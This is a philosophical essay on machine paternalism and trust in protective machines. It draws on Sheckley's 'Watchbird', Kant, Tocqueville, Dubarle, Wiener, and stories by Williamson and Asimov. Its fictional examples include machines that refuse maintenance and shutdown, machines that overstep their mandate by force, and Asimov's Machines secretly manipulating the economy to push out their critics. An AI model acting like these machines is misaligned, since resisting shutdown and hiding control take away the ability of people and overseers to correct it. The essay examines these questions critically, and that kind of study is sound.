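# The "Electronic Father": Machine Paternalism and Trust in Machine Guardians

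## What is the "electronic father", and where does the phrase come from?

The "electronic father" is a name for the worry that a society may give protective machines the work of preventing wrongdoing, along with the moral judgement this requires, and then stop seeing either as its own responsibility. The phrase comes from *Watchbird*, a science fiction story published in the February 1953 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction* by Robert Sheckley (1928–2005), an American writer known for comic and satirical short fiction. The main character, Gelsen, manufactures flying machines that prevent murder. When he asks his chief engineer whether the machines represent "a trend in human thinking" and suggests two names for it, "The mechanical god? The electronic father?", the engineer replies by describing the circuits.

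The phrase does not seem to have become a scholarly term. Philosophers have written about paternalism at length, but that literature only partly overlaps with this subject. The broader term "machine guardian" is more useful for the machines themselves. It means a device or program that acts to protect people or public order, whether or not a human makes each decision. Sheckley's watchbird is an extreme case, since nobody approves any of its interventions.

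### The machine and its five conditions

In the story, criminologists discover that people about to kill give off an unusual brain wave and unusual glandular secretions. Their first detector is too big to move. A few police stations get a smaller one, but officers cannot reach the scene in time. So the manufacturers put the detector into a small flying machine, the watchbird, and arm it with an electric shock. In the first rescue, a panicking thief named Dinelli is about to shoot a grocer who keeps walking towards his gun when the watchbird knocks him down. Sheckley assumes for the story that these signs exist and that a machine can read them.

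Some killers do not give off the signs. A watchbird that relied on them alone would stop an estimated 70 per cent of murders. To catch the rest, the manufacturers add learning circuits, with which each bird works out new ways of recognising murder and transmits them to all the others. No person monitors the exchange. Macintyre, the chief engineer, lists what the circuits contain:

1. The machine has a purpose, which is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
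2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism ends up "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of a living organism.
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes that a machine can detect.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
5. The machine can detect these others from data that fit the definition of murder.

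Macintyre thinks the list is foolproof, but it is weak because the learning conditions rely on the definition of murder. While a bird waits for the brain wave, the definition matters little, because the brain wave already identifies people who are about to kill someone. Once a bird may act without the brain wave, it has only the definition to guide it. The definition omits most of what "murder" means in law and custom. It does not require a human victim, intent or illegality, makes no allowance for consent, and does not specify what counts as a living organism.

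For some weeks none of this matters. A watchbird stops a hired killer named Greco, even though he feels nothing about his work and so gives off no signs. Violent crime falls by half, and then by half again. Then a bird stuns a slaughterhouse worker. Another breaks into a prison during an execution, knocks down the warden and two guards when they try to proceed, and guards the man in the electric chair. The birds strike a farmer who is whipping his horse and a hunter who is aiming at a deer. They stop fishermen from fishing, including one whose family is starving.

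So far the watchbirds have mostly broadened the meaning of "murder". Next they broaden "living organism". A watchbird gives an old man a mild shock to stop him swatting a fly, and the shock stops his heart. A watchbird drives a surgeon from the table as he begins an incision, and his patient dies. When one factory starts switching watchbirds off, the network classes the watchbirds themselves as living organisms. Maintenance now counts as murder, so the birds stop returning for their weekly check. A running car also counts as alive, so a sleepy driver cannot turn off his ignition. Eventually the network extends the class to crops, grass and the Earth itself, and farmers can neither plough nor harvest.

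Two features of the design make things worse. The definition covers only acts, so the famine that follows does not register; the reviewer at SFF Remembrance, a blog about older science fiction, picks out this blindness to killing by omission. The birds also measure their own success by the widened definition. With so many more acts counting as murder, the total rises steeply, the network treats the rise as proof that stunning has failed, and the birds begin to shock to kill. Ordinary homicide climbs as well. A police captain puts it 50 per cent up, because the watchbirds are busy with cars and spiders. (By the widened definition a watchbird's own fatal shocks ought to be murders too. Sheckley leaves that alone.)

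### The dispute over the learning circuits

Gelsen vaguely foresees some of this. At the meeting where the government approves the scheme, he says he is entirely in favour of a machine to stop murder. He objects only to the learning circuits, because he sees a moral danger in letting a machine make "decisions that are rightfully Man's". This is awkward for him, because he had earlier testified that the watchbird would not be fully efficient without them.

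Another manufacturer tells Gelsen that the watchbird will only reinforce decisions that honest men have always made. The government's representative agrees that it is sad to hand a human problem to a machine, but says there is no other way to stop a murderer before he strikes, and that restricting the watchbird "on philosophical grounds" would be unfair to the innocent people killed every year. Macintyre later tells Gelsen in private that a watchbird has no more will than a car or a thermometer, and that nobody can bribe a guardian without emotions.

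The representative's answer is better than the story's ending makes it look. It would have real force against someone who opposed the whole project, but Gelsen objects only to the learning circuits. Watchbirds without them already stop murderers before they strike in seven cases out of ten, by the official estimate, so the dispute is about the other three. The representative could fairly say that those victims have the same claim to protection as the rest. But someone then has to weigh their lives against what an unsupervised machine might do once it starts revising its own definition of murder. No one at the meeting tries to do this, and Gelsen, who cannot say what the danger is, gives way.

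After the failures begin, Gelsen and Macintyre disagree about what went wrong. Macintyre thinks they should have qualified the conditions, because everyone had assumed that the watchbirds would think as people do. He believes the machines only need to be told that some things that look like murder are not. Gelsen replies that nobody could qualify the conditions without knowing just what murder is and why, and that "if we knew that, we wouldn't need the watchbirds." His conclusion is wrong, since people can know what murder is and still need protection from murderers. His premise is more plausible. A list of exceptions would have to cover slaughter, surgery, hunting and harvest. It would also have to cover execution, and people disagree about how it should do so.

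By the second meeting, the country is short of food and the watchbirds will not let anyone turn them off. The manufacturers propose building Hawks, faster and better armoured machines that hunt watchbirds. Gelsen wants to let the watchbirds wear out instead, which Macintyre has said would take six months to a year, and to learn from the episode: "Use machines, yes, but not as judges and teachers and fathers." The representative tells him that refusing to build the Hawks will be treason.

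Gelsen's view changes considerably between the two meetings. At first he accepted a machine that picks out killers but objected to its capacity to learn. He now objects to giving a machine the job at all, which would rule out even the simple 70 per cent watchbird. He also has no answer for the hungry, although he himself had asked Macintyre what people were going to eat in six months. Another manufacturer has just reminded him, fairly, that people are being killed and that parts of the country already have famine. Yet the appeal to lives at stake had already overridden Gelsen's objection to the learning circuits, and it is now used to justify the Hawks, which have learning circuits but no restricting circuits, because adding restrictions would have taken too long. In the last lines a Hawk discovers that it could kill other living organisms besides watchbirds.

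### Three worries in one story

Gelsen leaves that meeting wondering whether he knew what he meant. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance finds it similarly hard to tell what Sheckley is for or against, and doubts that the story holds much beyond a general message about hubris. The reviewer may well be right about Sheckley's convictions, but the plot contains three complaints that should be considered separately, because fixing one would not fix the others.

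One complaint is that a machine makes a decision that belongs to people, which would be objectionable even if the machine never made a mistake. Greco's death is the clearest example. The watchbird has identified him correctly, since he is a hired killer with his gun out. It knocks him down twice, and when he keeps trying to aim, it kills him. He is never charged or tried, and the man he was sent to shoot walks to his car without noticing anything.

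Another is that a machine applies a rule without understanding it. The fly and the ignition key are examples. Theory-Practice's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a short notice on a University of Sydney site, attributes the whole catastrophe to learning combined with "absolute literal-mindedness". Better definitions or a more capable machine could in principle fix this problem, which is why Macintyre stays cheerful for so long.

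The execution scene shows that one of these two complaints can apply without the other. Opponents of capital punishment may think that the watchbird applied its rule correctly and prevented a killing. Even so, it overrode a legal decision by force.

The remaining worry is that the people stop feeling responsible. At the first meeting, the manufacturers act like saviours. At the second, one company's president says that they do not feel responsible for what has happened, because it was a government project and the government must accept the responsibility, "both moral and financial". Gelsen despises this, and tells Macintyre that the fault is his own and everyone's. He also forwards the lawsuits on his desk to the government. He concludes that such things come "of giving a machine the job that was our own responsibility."

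Even a watchbird that worked perfectly would not prevent this, and might encourage it. Gelsen's doubts fade while crime is falling. When he hears about the slaughterhouse worker, he first tells the meat packers to mechanise. He changes the human practice to suit the machine, and only afterwards wonders whether the circuits need attention.

### Is the watchbird a paternalist?

The word "father" suggests paternalism, which has fairly exact definitions. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, if that person has not consented to it, and if whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise serve their good. A standard example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety.

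Writers on the subject divide paternalism into soft and hard forms, usually illustrating the difference with a case from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the source of most of the modern debate. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill would allow a bystander to seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed or not really voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits interference, at least sometimes, with a man who knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross it anyway. This way of drawing the line owes most to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, and *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), a handbook chapter, examines several alternatives.

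Harm prevention, unlike paternalism, means interfering with a person to stop him from harming someone else. Mill thought it the only purpose for which society may rightfully use force on an adult against his will. In his earlier essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin pointed out that Mill's "one very simple principle" is really at least two. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion, and the second is that a person's own good never is. The dispute over paternalism concerns the second. Dworkin assumed that nobody rejects the first, except perhaps extreme pacifists and anarchists.

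On these definitions, the watchbird that knocks down Dinelli is a guardian but not a paternalist, because it interferes with him without his consent for the grocer's sake, not his own. Grill (2012) gives a further reason in the encyclopedia article *Paternalism*, where he notes that restricting a person's choice counts as interference only if the choice is within that person's legitimate control. He calls the limits of that control "largely an unsolved puzzle", but shooting a grocer is outside them on any view. The familiar arguments against paternalism therefore do not apply to the watchbird in its original job, and anyone who objects to it needs other arguments.

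Mill says that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before it happens. But he also warns that the power to prevent crime is far more open to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any legitimate freedom can fairly be described as making some offence easier. The watchbirds go wrong in much the same way. Dinelli is evidently preparing a crime when he levels his gun, but a driver reaching for his ignition key is a suspect only under a description loose enough to cover almost everyone.

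Two cases come closer to paternalism proper. In the operating theatre the watchbird restrains the surgeon in order to protect the patient. Assuming the patient had agreed to the operation, this resembles what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, in which protecting one group means restricting another, and the harm is one that the protected people could have avoided if they chose. The watchbird overrides the patient's choice by way of the surgeon's hands. The other case is suicide, which Sheckley never shows. The definition of murder in the circuits does not require the killer and the victim to be different organisms. Read literally, it would send a watchbird to stop a person from ending his own life however carefully he had considered it, and that would be hard paternalism of the plainest sort. (Both cases assume that a machine can act for someone's good, as Dworkin's third condition demands,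 and that is itself open to dispute.)

Gelsen uses the word differently from the philosophers. The father in Gelsen's phrase stands for a father's authority over adults whom someone has placed in the position of children. A father at home protects children from their own mistakes, but he also stops them hitting each other, decides who was in the wrong, and does not need their agreement. Grill traces the political use of the metaphor to the seventeenth century, when Robert Filmer defended the rule of kings as a "right of fatherhood" passed down from Adam, and John Locke answered him with the natural rights of individuals. When "paternalism" came into use in the late nineteenth century, it mostly described a more or less calculated benevolence of kings towards subjects, factory owners towards workers and slaveholders towards slaves. Mill exempted children from his principle because they need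 protection "against their own actions as well as against external injury", and he objected to "paternal" government because it extended the same treatment to grown labourers.

*Legal Paternalism* (Feinberg, 1971) argues that a state that acts on the principle that "daddy knows best" becomes the permanent guardian of its citizens' interests. Adults whom it treats as children "will come in time to be like children" because, in Feinberg's view, people who may not choose for themselves soon lose the power to judge. He was writing about laws that protect people from themselves, but his prediction does not depend on whose good the guardian is trying to protect. If it is true, it explains how the loss of responsibility that Gelsen feared could happen.

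Sheckley's people only partly fit it. They quickly learn what sets off the watchbirds and stop doing it, much as small children learn a rule without being told the reason. But their judgement seems intact. Jackson, the sleepy driver, correctly tells the bird that a car is not alive and that he is not trying to kill it, yet he still leaves the key alone.

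## Why did people expect machines to take over the guardian's role?

The fear of a fatherly guardian is much older than the computer. Philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries feared priests, kings and ministries in that role, and they had already worked out much of what Gelsen says about the watchbirds. In the 1940s a machine appeared that could conceivably do the guardian's work, when a world war and the atomic bomb had left many people with a low opinion of human guardians.

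### Guardians before machines

In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, the German philosopher Kant defines "minority" as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He applies the term to adults, and he thinks their minority is usually their own fault because they have the understanding and lack only the courage to use it. He says it is comfortable to rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for choosing a diet, since people who can pay others to think for them need not think for themselves.

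The guardians then make the arrangement hard to leave. Kant compares them to people who confine placid animals to a walking cart, a frame used to teach small children to walk, and then show them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. The danger is real but small. A few falls would teach them to walk, but the sight of a fall frightens most of them out of trying. This account applies easily to machines because it requires only a service that people are glad to buy and enough time for them to get out of practice. The guardian need not be wicked. Kant himself calls precepts and formulas "mechanical instruments" that keep people in minority, though he means ready-made rules, not devices.

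Kant also denies that one generation may bind the next. His example is a synod whose members swear to an unalterable creed to keep permanent guardianship over the people. He declares such a contract void, even if parliaments and peace treaties confirm it. He allows a person to postpone his own enlightenment for a while, but not to renounce it for posterity. By this standard, a guardian that later generations could neither question nor dismiss would be illegitimate however well it behaved.

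Nine years later, in *Theory and Practice*, Kant considered a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children and decides for them how they ought to be happy. They would depend on the ruler's judgement, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even though the ruler means well. People disagree about what happiness is, so no law aimed at making them happy could respect everyone's freedom. Subjects who depend on a ruler's kindness also have no rights to claim against him if he stops being kind.

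None of this makes Kant an opponent of force. He thinks public law should secure each person against attack, by coercion where necessary, so a guardian that only stopped robbers would not be a paternal ruler in his sense. What would matter is the law it enforced, which for Kant must be one that a whole people could have agreed to. (His idea of a full citizen was narrow. Women, servants, shop assistants and labourers get no vote, so a great many adults in his free state live under laws that other people make for them.)

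The French political writer Tocqueville, in the second part of *Democracy in America* (1840), thought that democracies were especially likely to end up with fatherly government, and that they would vote for it. He expected their rulers to be guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined "an immense and tutelary power" above a crowd of equal and isolated people, which provides for their security, manages their main concerns and regulates their inheritances. It would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared them for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood". It seldom forces anyone to act, but its network of small, uniform rules prevents people from doing things, and every day it leaves them less occasion to use their own will.

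It matters to Tocqueville's argument that the rules are small. He says he would be inclined to think freedom less necessary in great matters than in little ones, if people could have one without the other, because daily obedience wears down the character in a way that obedience on a few grave occasions does not. Elections do not solve the problem, because people console themselves with the thought that they chose their guardians, and then choose badly once they have lost the habit of governing themselves. Feinberg makes much the same prediction about adults whom the law treats as children, but Tocqueville explains more of how it would happen. His explanation is still a conjecture about habit, drawn from reflection on France and America, and he concedes that an elected guardian is far preferable to one who answers to nobody.

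He also explains why no earlier ruler had attempted this. The Roman emperors had unlimited power and used it cruelly, but most of daily life lay beyond their reach. If anyone had thought of directing every subject personally, "the want of information", a poor administrative system and the inequality of conditions would soon have stopped him. Computers can remove the first two obstacles.

### Dubarle's governing machine

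On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the governing machine") by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. The article reviewed *Cybernetics*, in which the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had named a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *La machine à gouverner*, a historical study of the article, Triclot (2010) points out that it appeared only about two months after Wiener's book, when hardly any machine deserved to be called a computer.

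*Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints Dubarle's article in full. Dubarle begins with calculating machines that can work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell takes to land. A skilled human calculator would need at least two days. He groups these machines with others, some built and some only planned, that sort information, run a postal cheque office or play chess. All of them collect data, work methodically on a set problem and, where necessary, carry out the solution. He then asks whether a machine could do the same for a society.

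Such a machine would gather information, for instance on production and markets. It would combine this with the average psychology of the population and the "mesures" that can be taken at a given moment to work out how the situation would most probably develop. Wiener's English version translates "mesures" as "measurements", but the French word can also mean policy measures. Triclot reads it that way, which fits the rest of the article better because the machine is also supposed to find the most favourable decision. The machine could predict only probabilities, because human affairs cannot be predicted with certainty.

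Dubarle thought existing devices showed that a governing machine was possible in principle. An anti-aircraft predictor already estimated where a pilot would soon be from his type of aircraft, his recent course and his knowledge that he was under fire. A chess-playing machine, which was at least conceivable, showed that a machine could choose good moves as well as forecast them. John von Neumann's theory of games connected this to politics, since government could be seen as a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with a governing machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game, and the only one coordinating all the parts. It could leave any other player a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan simply by playing well, without violence.

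Dubarle hoped that the machine might make up, "for good or for evil", for the plain inadequacy of politicians and their customary methods. He did not expect this soon. He saw the amount of information as a serious problem and the instability of prediction as a worse one, because people react to the results of the game and their reactions change its rules. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just forecast Truman's defeat in the American presidential election.

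His fear follows from that technical difficulty. He could see only two conditions that would make the human game stable enough to calculate. The first is that most players are unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, and the skilled players might arrange to keep them that way. The second is that people are willing to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players, which is close to the bargain Tocqueville thought democracies would accept. If the machine cannot predict free people, those who run it have a reason to make people less free. He feared the result could be a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" was possible only through deliberate injustice, a world worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

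The argument is weaker than its tone suggests, because governments often plan with unstable forecasts, and a state that accepted frequent mistakes would not need to stupefy its citizens. Dubarle himself soon became less alarmed. Triclot quotes him telling readers of the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. The journal's editor, Albert Béguin, continued to raise the alarm.

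Triclot's explanation of why Dubarle saw a government in a calculating machine is probably the best available answer to why people expected machines to become guardians. Louis Couffignal, who led the French effort to build a large calculator until it failed and ended in 1952, modelled his machine on an office of human calculators. He described its layout as above all a problem in the scientific organisation of work. Anyone who thought of a computer as an office without clerks could easily imagine a larger one as a ministry. This fitted Tocqueville's expectation that the tutelary power would work through administration.

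### Wiener's reply

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, translated a long passage of Dubarle's article and answered it. He thought the danger lay in the people who would use the governing machine, since the machine itself was "far too crude and imperfect" to act with any purpose of its own. A person or bloc might use such machines to tighten control over everyone else, or political leaders might govern without the machine, by techniques as narrow as if a machine had produced them. He believed that both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this with game theory, and that together they had a governing machine made up largely of officials. Wiener considered any army, bureau or corporation that uses people as cogs to be a machine in the full sense.

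However, he also saw danger in the machines themselves. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death at work. A machine that can learn is like the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have. He therefore argued that people should not let a machine decide their conduct unless they have examined the laws that govern its actions and know that they can accept its principles.

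Wiener also indicates what such an examination should look for. A builder can give a learning machine "preferences", which experience may change, or "constraints", which stay fixed. If the rules of chess are not constraints, a learning chess machine may turn without warning into a machine for something else. The makers of Sheckley's watchbirds make this mistake when they let the machines revise the meaning of "murder" as they learn.

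Wiener's best-known remark on the subject is about responsibility. A person who throws the problem of his responsibility onto a machine, whether or not it can learn, will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". He connects this with a national failing. Americans had plenty of "know-how", he wrote, and very little "know-what", by which he meant a sense of what their purposes ought to be. His example is an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and took no interest in the music, only in the mechanism. (Gelsen's chief engineer would have liked the piano.)

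Later French writers applied the point to bureaucracy. In 1980 *Le Monde* printed a piece by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's. Kalfon reported that the average French person was on file two hundred times, and that the country was adding 120,000 automated files a year. He argued that computers made officials more effective but no wiser, since people still had to think up the questions, and that people who hid behind the machine's lack of responsibility were giving up their freedom. His "governing machines" were databases, which were more ordinary than Dubarle's machines and already in use.

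By the end of the 1950s Wiener was less sure that the machines themselves were harmless. In his 1950 book he had warned readers not to take too seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's fantasy of machines conquering mankind. But in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that as machines improved, the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer". Learning programs had changed his mind. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, a draughts program could now beat the man who wrote it.

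Wiener also worried about the speed of machines. People may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, but not soon enough for their criticism to do any good. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch is not enough, because someone also has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

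Tocqueville had defended legal formalities on similar grounds. He thought they slow down the strong and give the weak time to assess their situation, and that democracies need them precisely because democratic peoples find them irritating. A guardian that acts before anyone can object removes that delay, and many people would count its speed as a merit.

Wiener also draws an argument from slavery. He says owners want a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, so the clever Greek slave often ended up directing his Roman master. This argument is weaker than the bottle factory example, because a slave has interests of his own and Wiener gives no reason to suppose that a machine has any. The factory example doesn't require the machine to have interests, since it ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do.

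### Two stories in which the protection works

Wiener's examples all end in what their owners would recognise as failure. Two American science fiction stories from the same years, both first published in *Astounding Science Fiction*, describe machines that work as promised.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, discovers that a rival agency has opened, offering graceful black humanoids whose name plates read "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them tells him that they have eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets. Their brochure shows a woman toiling at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, then enjoying herself while humanoids do the work. That evening Underhill, who likes working with his hands, mends a sagging screen door.

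The humanoids do everything the brochure promises, and nobody is poor, overworked or in danger. But most things that people enjoy carry some risk, so people may no longer drive, use tools or cook for themselves. Underhill's daughter, who had hoped to be a great musician, gives up music because the humanoids play better than she ever will. Those who remain unhappy can expect brain surgery. Sledge, an old man who lodges with the family, turns out to be the inventor. He built the humanoids after a ruinous war fought with weapons based on his own discoveries, and he made sure that no human could ever change their directive because he did not trust people. (The 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* presented a similar arrangement as sound policy.) He tries to destroy their central controls and fails. The humanoids then operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that his memory of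 inventing them was a delusion. Underhill is left sitting with his hands folded on his knees, assuring the machines that he is perfectly happy.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950, is set in the middle of the twenty-first century, when four great computers, the Machines, manage the world's economy. War and unemployment have ended, but small faults begin to appear, such as a surplus of steel, a canal behind schedule and a mercury mine in difficulty. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to ban it. Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him not to bother, because the Machines have already allowed for the disobedience. They produce the faults deliberately to remove certain opponents from influence with as little harm as possible,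 because humanity would suffer if it lost the Machines. They will not explain this, since doing so would hurt people's pride.

Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. Byerley finds the prospect horrible, Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, and Asimov ends the conversation without settling the matter.

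Calvin is right that Byerley compares the Machines with a degree of self-government that few people have ever had. But the Machines, unlike the weather, single out people who complain about them and arrange for them to lose their jobs. People can also study economic forces and argue over how to respond, which they cannot do with a plan the Machines refuse to disclose. Calvin admits that no one knows what the ultimate good of humanity is, and that the Machines might conclude that it requires a simpler civilisation with fewer people. Nobody could then check whether they were right. The Machines also hide their control, whereas Kant's subjects knew that they depended on a ruler's kindness.

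The two stories describe different problems. Williamson's humanoids act almost openly, and their protection itself harms people by leaving them with nothing to do. Asimov's Machines leave people their jobs, politics and self-respect, but Byerley, who holds the highest office in the world, complains that he does not govern.

A defender of machine guardians could reply to Williamson that the humanoids are badly made. They count cuts and bruises as harm but not boredom or humiliation, so they are another monkey's paw, and a better guardian would let Underhill mend his door. This is a good reply, and Asimov in effect imagines that better guardian, since his Machines count wounded pride as a harm. But to avoid wounding people's pride, the Machines have to hide how much they control. Underhill might not enjoy mending his door if he knew that a humanoid had considered whether to let him use a hammer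 and had decided it would be good for him.

### Which fears need a faulty machine?

Several of these fears depend on something going wrong. The monkey's paw, the bottle factory and the chess machine that takes up another occupation all fail to do what their owners wanted. Wiener's argument about speed also depends on this, because being unable to stop a machine in time matters only if it may do something that needs stopping. Better definitions, firmer constraints and earlier warnings would reduce all of these dangers, even if nothing could eliminate them.

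Dubarle's state and Wiener's bloc of ambitious people both need a machine that works. The better it predicts the population, the more useful it is to its owner, so an engineer who improved it would make the problem worse. Whether such a machine counts as faulty depends on whose purposes it ought to serve, which is a political question.

Williamson's story can be read as showing a flaw in the guardian or a problem with guardianship itself, depending on whether a guardian with a fuller idea of harm could protect people without making them useless. Byerley's complaint does not depend on any fault in the Machines, because he would have lost his say even if every decision they made was correct. Their secrecy only means that he cannot find out whether the decisions are correct.

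For Tocqueville, a guardian that succeeded would do more damage than one that failed. Kant thought that people learn to walk by falling, and a guardian that often let them fall would at least keep them in practice. One that never failed would give them no reason to keep judging for themselves. This prediction would be false if people lived for generations under a perfect guardian and remained as capable as before. Kant's objection to paternal government would still hold in that case, because it concerns the rights of people whose happiness someone else arranges, however capable they are.

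## Can a machine be paternalistic?

Under Dworkin's third condition, an act is paternalistic only if whoever does it believes it will benefit the other person. Speed limiters and thermostats have no such beliefs. So either these devices are never paternalistic, or the belief belongs to someone else, or the condition is too strict. This matters in practice because users have someone to argue with if the paternalism depends on a person's motive, but may have no one if a device can be paternalistic without a motive.

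### Whose motive counts?

The simplest answer is that a machine can be paternalistic in the same way as a law. Neither has beliefs, but philosophers call a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets paternalistic because of legislators' reasons for passing it. Similarly, the designer, the owner or the state can be the paternalist and use the device as a means. They don't need a particular user in mind, just as legislators don't need to know each motorcyclist. This answer also covers software that devises its own interventions, as long as someone chose its goal.

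In *Technological Paternalism* (2003), the Norwegian medical ethicist Hofmann accepts this answer but finds it trivial. He thinks technology can also limit people's autonomy when no one means it to, and he examines whether "paternalism" is the right word for four complaints about modern medicine. He judges them by another of Dworkin's definitions, which also requires an intention to help.

One complaint is that medicine has become too complicated for patients, so experts decide for them. This meets the definition of paternalism, and it is soft paternalism if patients cannot understand their choices, though many people would reply that technology has given patients more choice. Critics also complain that X-rays and laboratory results have displaced the patient's account of being ill. Screening goes further, because the doctor approaches someone who feels well and turns him into a patient.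 In Hofmann's example, a doctor orders a predictive test out of concern, the result is positive, and the patient's health insurance becomes extremely expensive, which the doctor had not considered. The last complaint is that hospitals use machines too soon and too often, without benefit to the patient, as if under some collective compulsion.

In that last case patients lose some control, but nobody limits it in order to help them. Hofmann concedes that this is not paternalism "in the strict formal sense". He considers calling it something else, such as "technological imperative", but prefers to widen the old concept, because "paternalism" suggests caring control as well as abuse and draws attention to responsibility for whole systems. The other name seems better. A patient whom a hospital tests too much out of habit has a real grievance, but nobody presumed to know his good better than he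 does, and if he calls it paternalism he will look for someone who did.

The term "technology paternalism" comes from *Technology paternalism* (Spiekermann and Pallas, 2006), a paper about ubiquitous computing, the plan to put small networked computers into everyday objects. One of its examples is a car that beeps when the driver has not fastened his seat belt. A blog post, *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (Nova, 2008), quotes the paper's definition, which adds to ordinary paternalism that machines act autonomously and that their coded rules may leave nobody able to overrule them. Spiekermann and Pallas propose a general "right for the last word" as the remedy. This shifts attention from the machine's motive, which is hard to establish, to whether people can override the machine.

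*Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015) explains why the override matters so much. Millar argues that some devices settle a moral question while they are in use, contrary to the common view that devices are morally neutral tools. He compares them to a moral proxy, such as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient. His main example is an implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heartbeat and gives a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Jane, a fictional patient based on real accounts, agrees to have one after a heart attack. Three years later, during a meeting at work, it gives her seven series of shocks, each like a kick from a horse, and saves her life.

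As long as Jane wants resuscitation, the defibrillator does what a good proxy would do. If she later decides that she would rather die than go through it again, but has no means of turning the device off herself, it will still shock her. The device has not changed, but it now enforces a decision she has withdrawn. Millar's argument does not require the device to have a mind, and he thinks engineers can put users in this position by accident.

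Pullman and Hodgkinson's *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* describes a real patient who asked a hospital to remove his defibrillator. It had saved his life at least twice, and his doctors warned him that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. Although they judged him competent to decide, the ethics consultation lasted more than eight months. A hospice patient in *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (2025) wanted his device turned off so that it would not prolong his dying, and the ethics consultants supported him. If anyone in the first case was paternalistic, it was the people who hesitated, though their hesitation may have been proper given what was at stake.

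These cases suggest a better version of the first answer, in which the motive that counts is that of whoever keeps the switch out of the user's reach. The engineers who designed Jane's defibrillator wanted what she wanted, so their aims do little to show whether the device is paternalistic. If nobody ever considered whether she should be able to turn it off, the design is careless but not yet paternalistic. It becomes paternalistic when someone points out the problem and the manufacturer leaves the design unchanged because patients might choose badly. The case for calling the manufacturer paternalistic would be different and weaker if it feared only accidental deactivation, since it would then be protecting the patient's choice from accidents.

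### A car and a speed limit

The rival answer is that function is enough, so a device is paternalistic if it restrains people and thereby protects them, whatever anyone intended. A car that responds to the speed limit is a good test, because engineers can build the response at several strengths. Suppose a driver is doing 70 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50. In one version, he is alone in his car on an empty road, so nobody else could get hurt. In the other, people are walking along the roadside.

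| What the car does | Driver alone | Pedestrians nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Displays the limit | Gives him information and leaves the choice to him | Gives him information that he owes it to others to use |
| Sounds a warning | Puts mild pressure on him, more if he cannot silence it | Reminds him of a duty |
| Stiffens the pedal | Checks that he means it, as soft paternalism would | Discourages harm to others but does not prevent it |
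| Cannot exceed the limit | Overrides an informed choice, which is hard paternalism if the aim is his safety | Prevents harm to others |

The stiff pedal closely resembles Mill's bridge. A driver who missed the sign feels the resistance and eases off, as he would have wanted to anyway, while one who saw it presses harder and goes on. The pedal holds the driver back only until his response shows whether he saw the sign. An absolute limit restrains both drivers, although it does only what the one who missed the sign would have asked for. So a device's strength does not determine whether its paternalism is soft or hard. Conly (2013) points out in *Against Autonomy* that people use these words sometimes for the method and sometimes for whether the person would agree if informed. In the second sense, which is the one that matters for Mill's bridge, even a locked pedal can be soft.

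When pedestrians are present, paternalism is mostly not an issue, because the car restrains the driver for their sake. A driver who complains that his safety is his own business has misunderstood whose safety the restraint protects. He can still object that the limit is too low or the sensor unreliable, but those are objections to a traffic rule rather than to paternalism.

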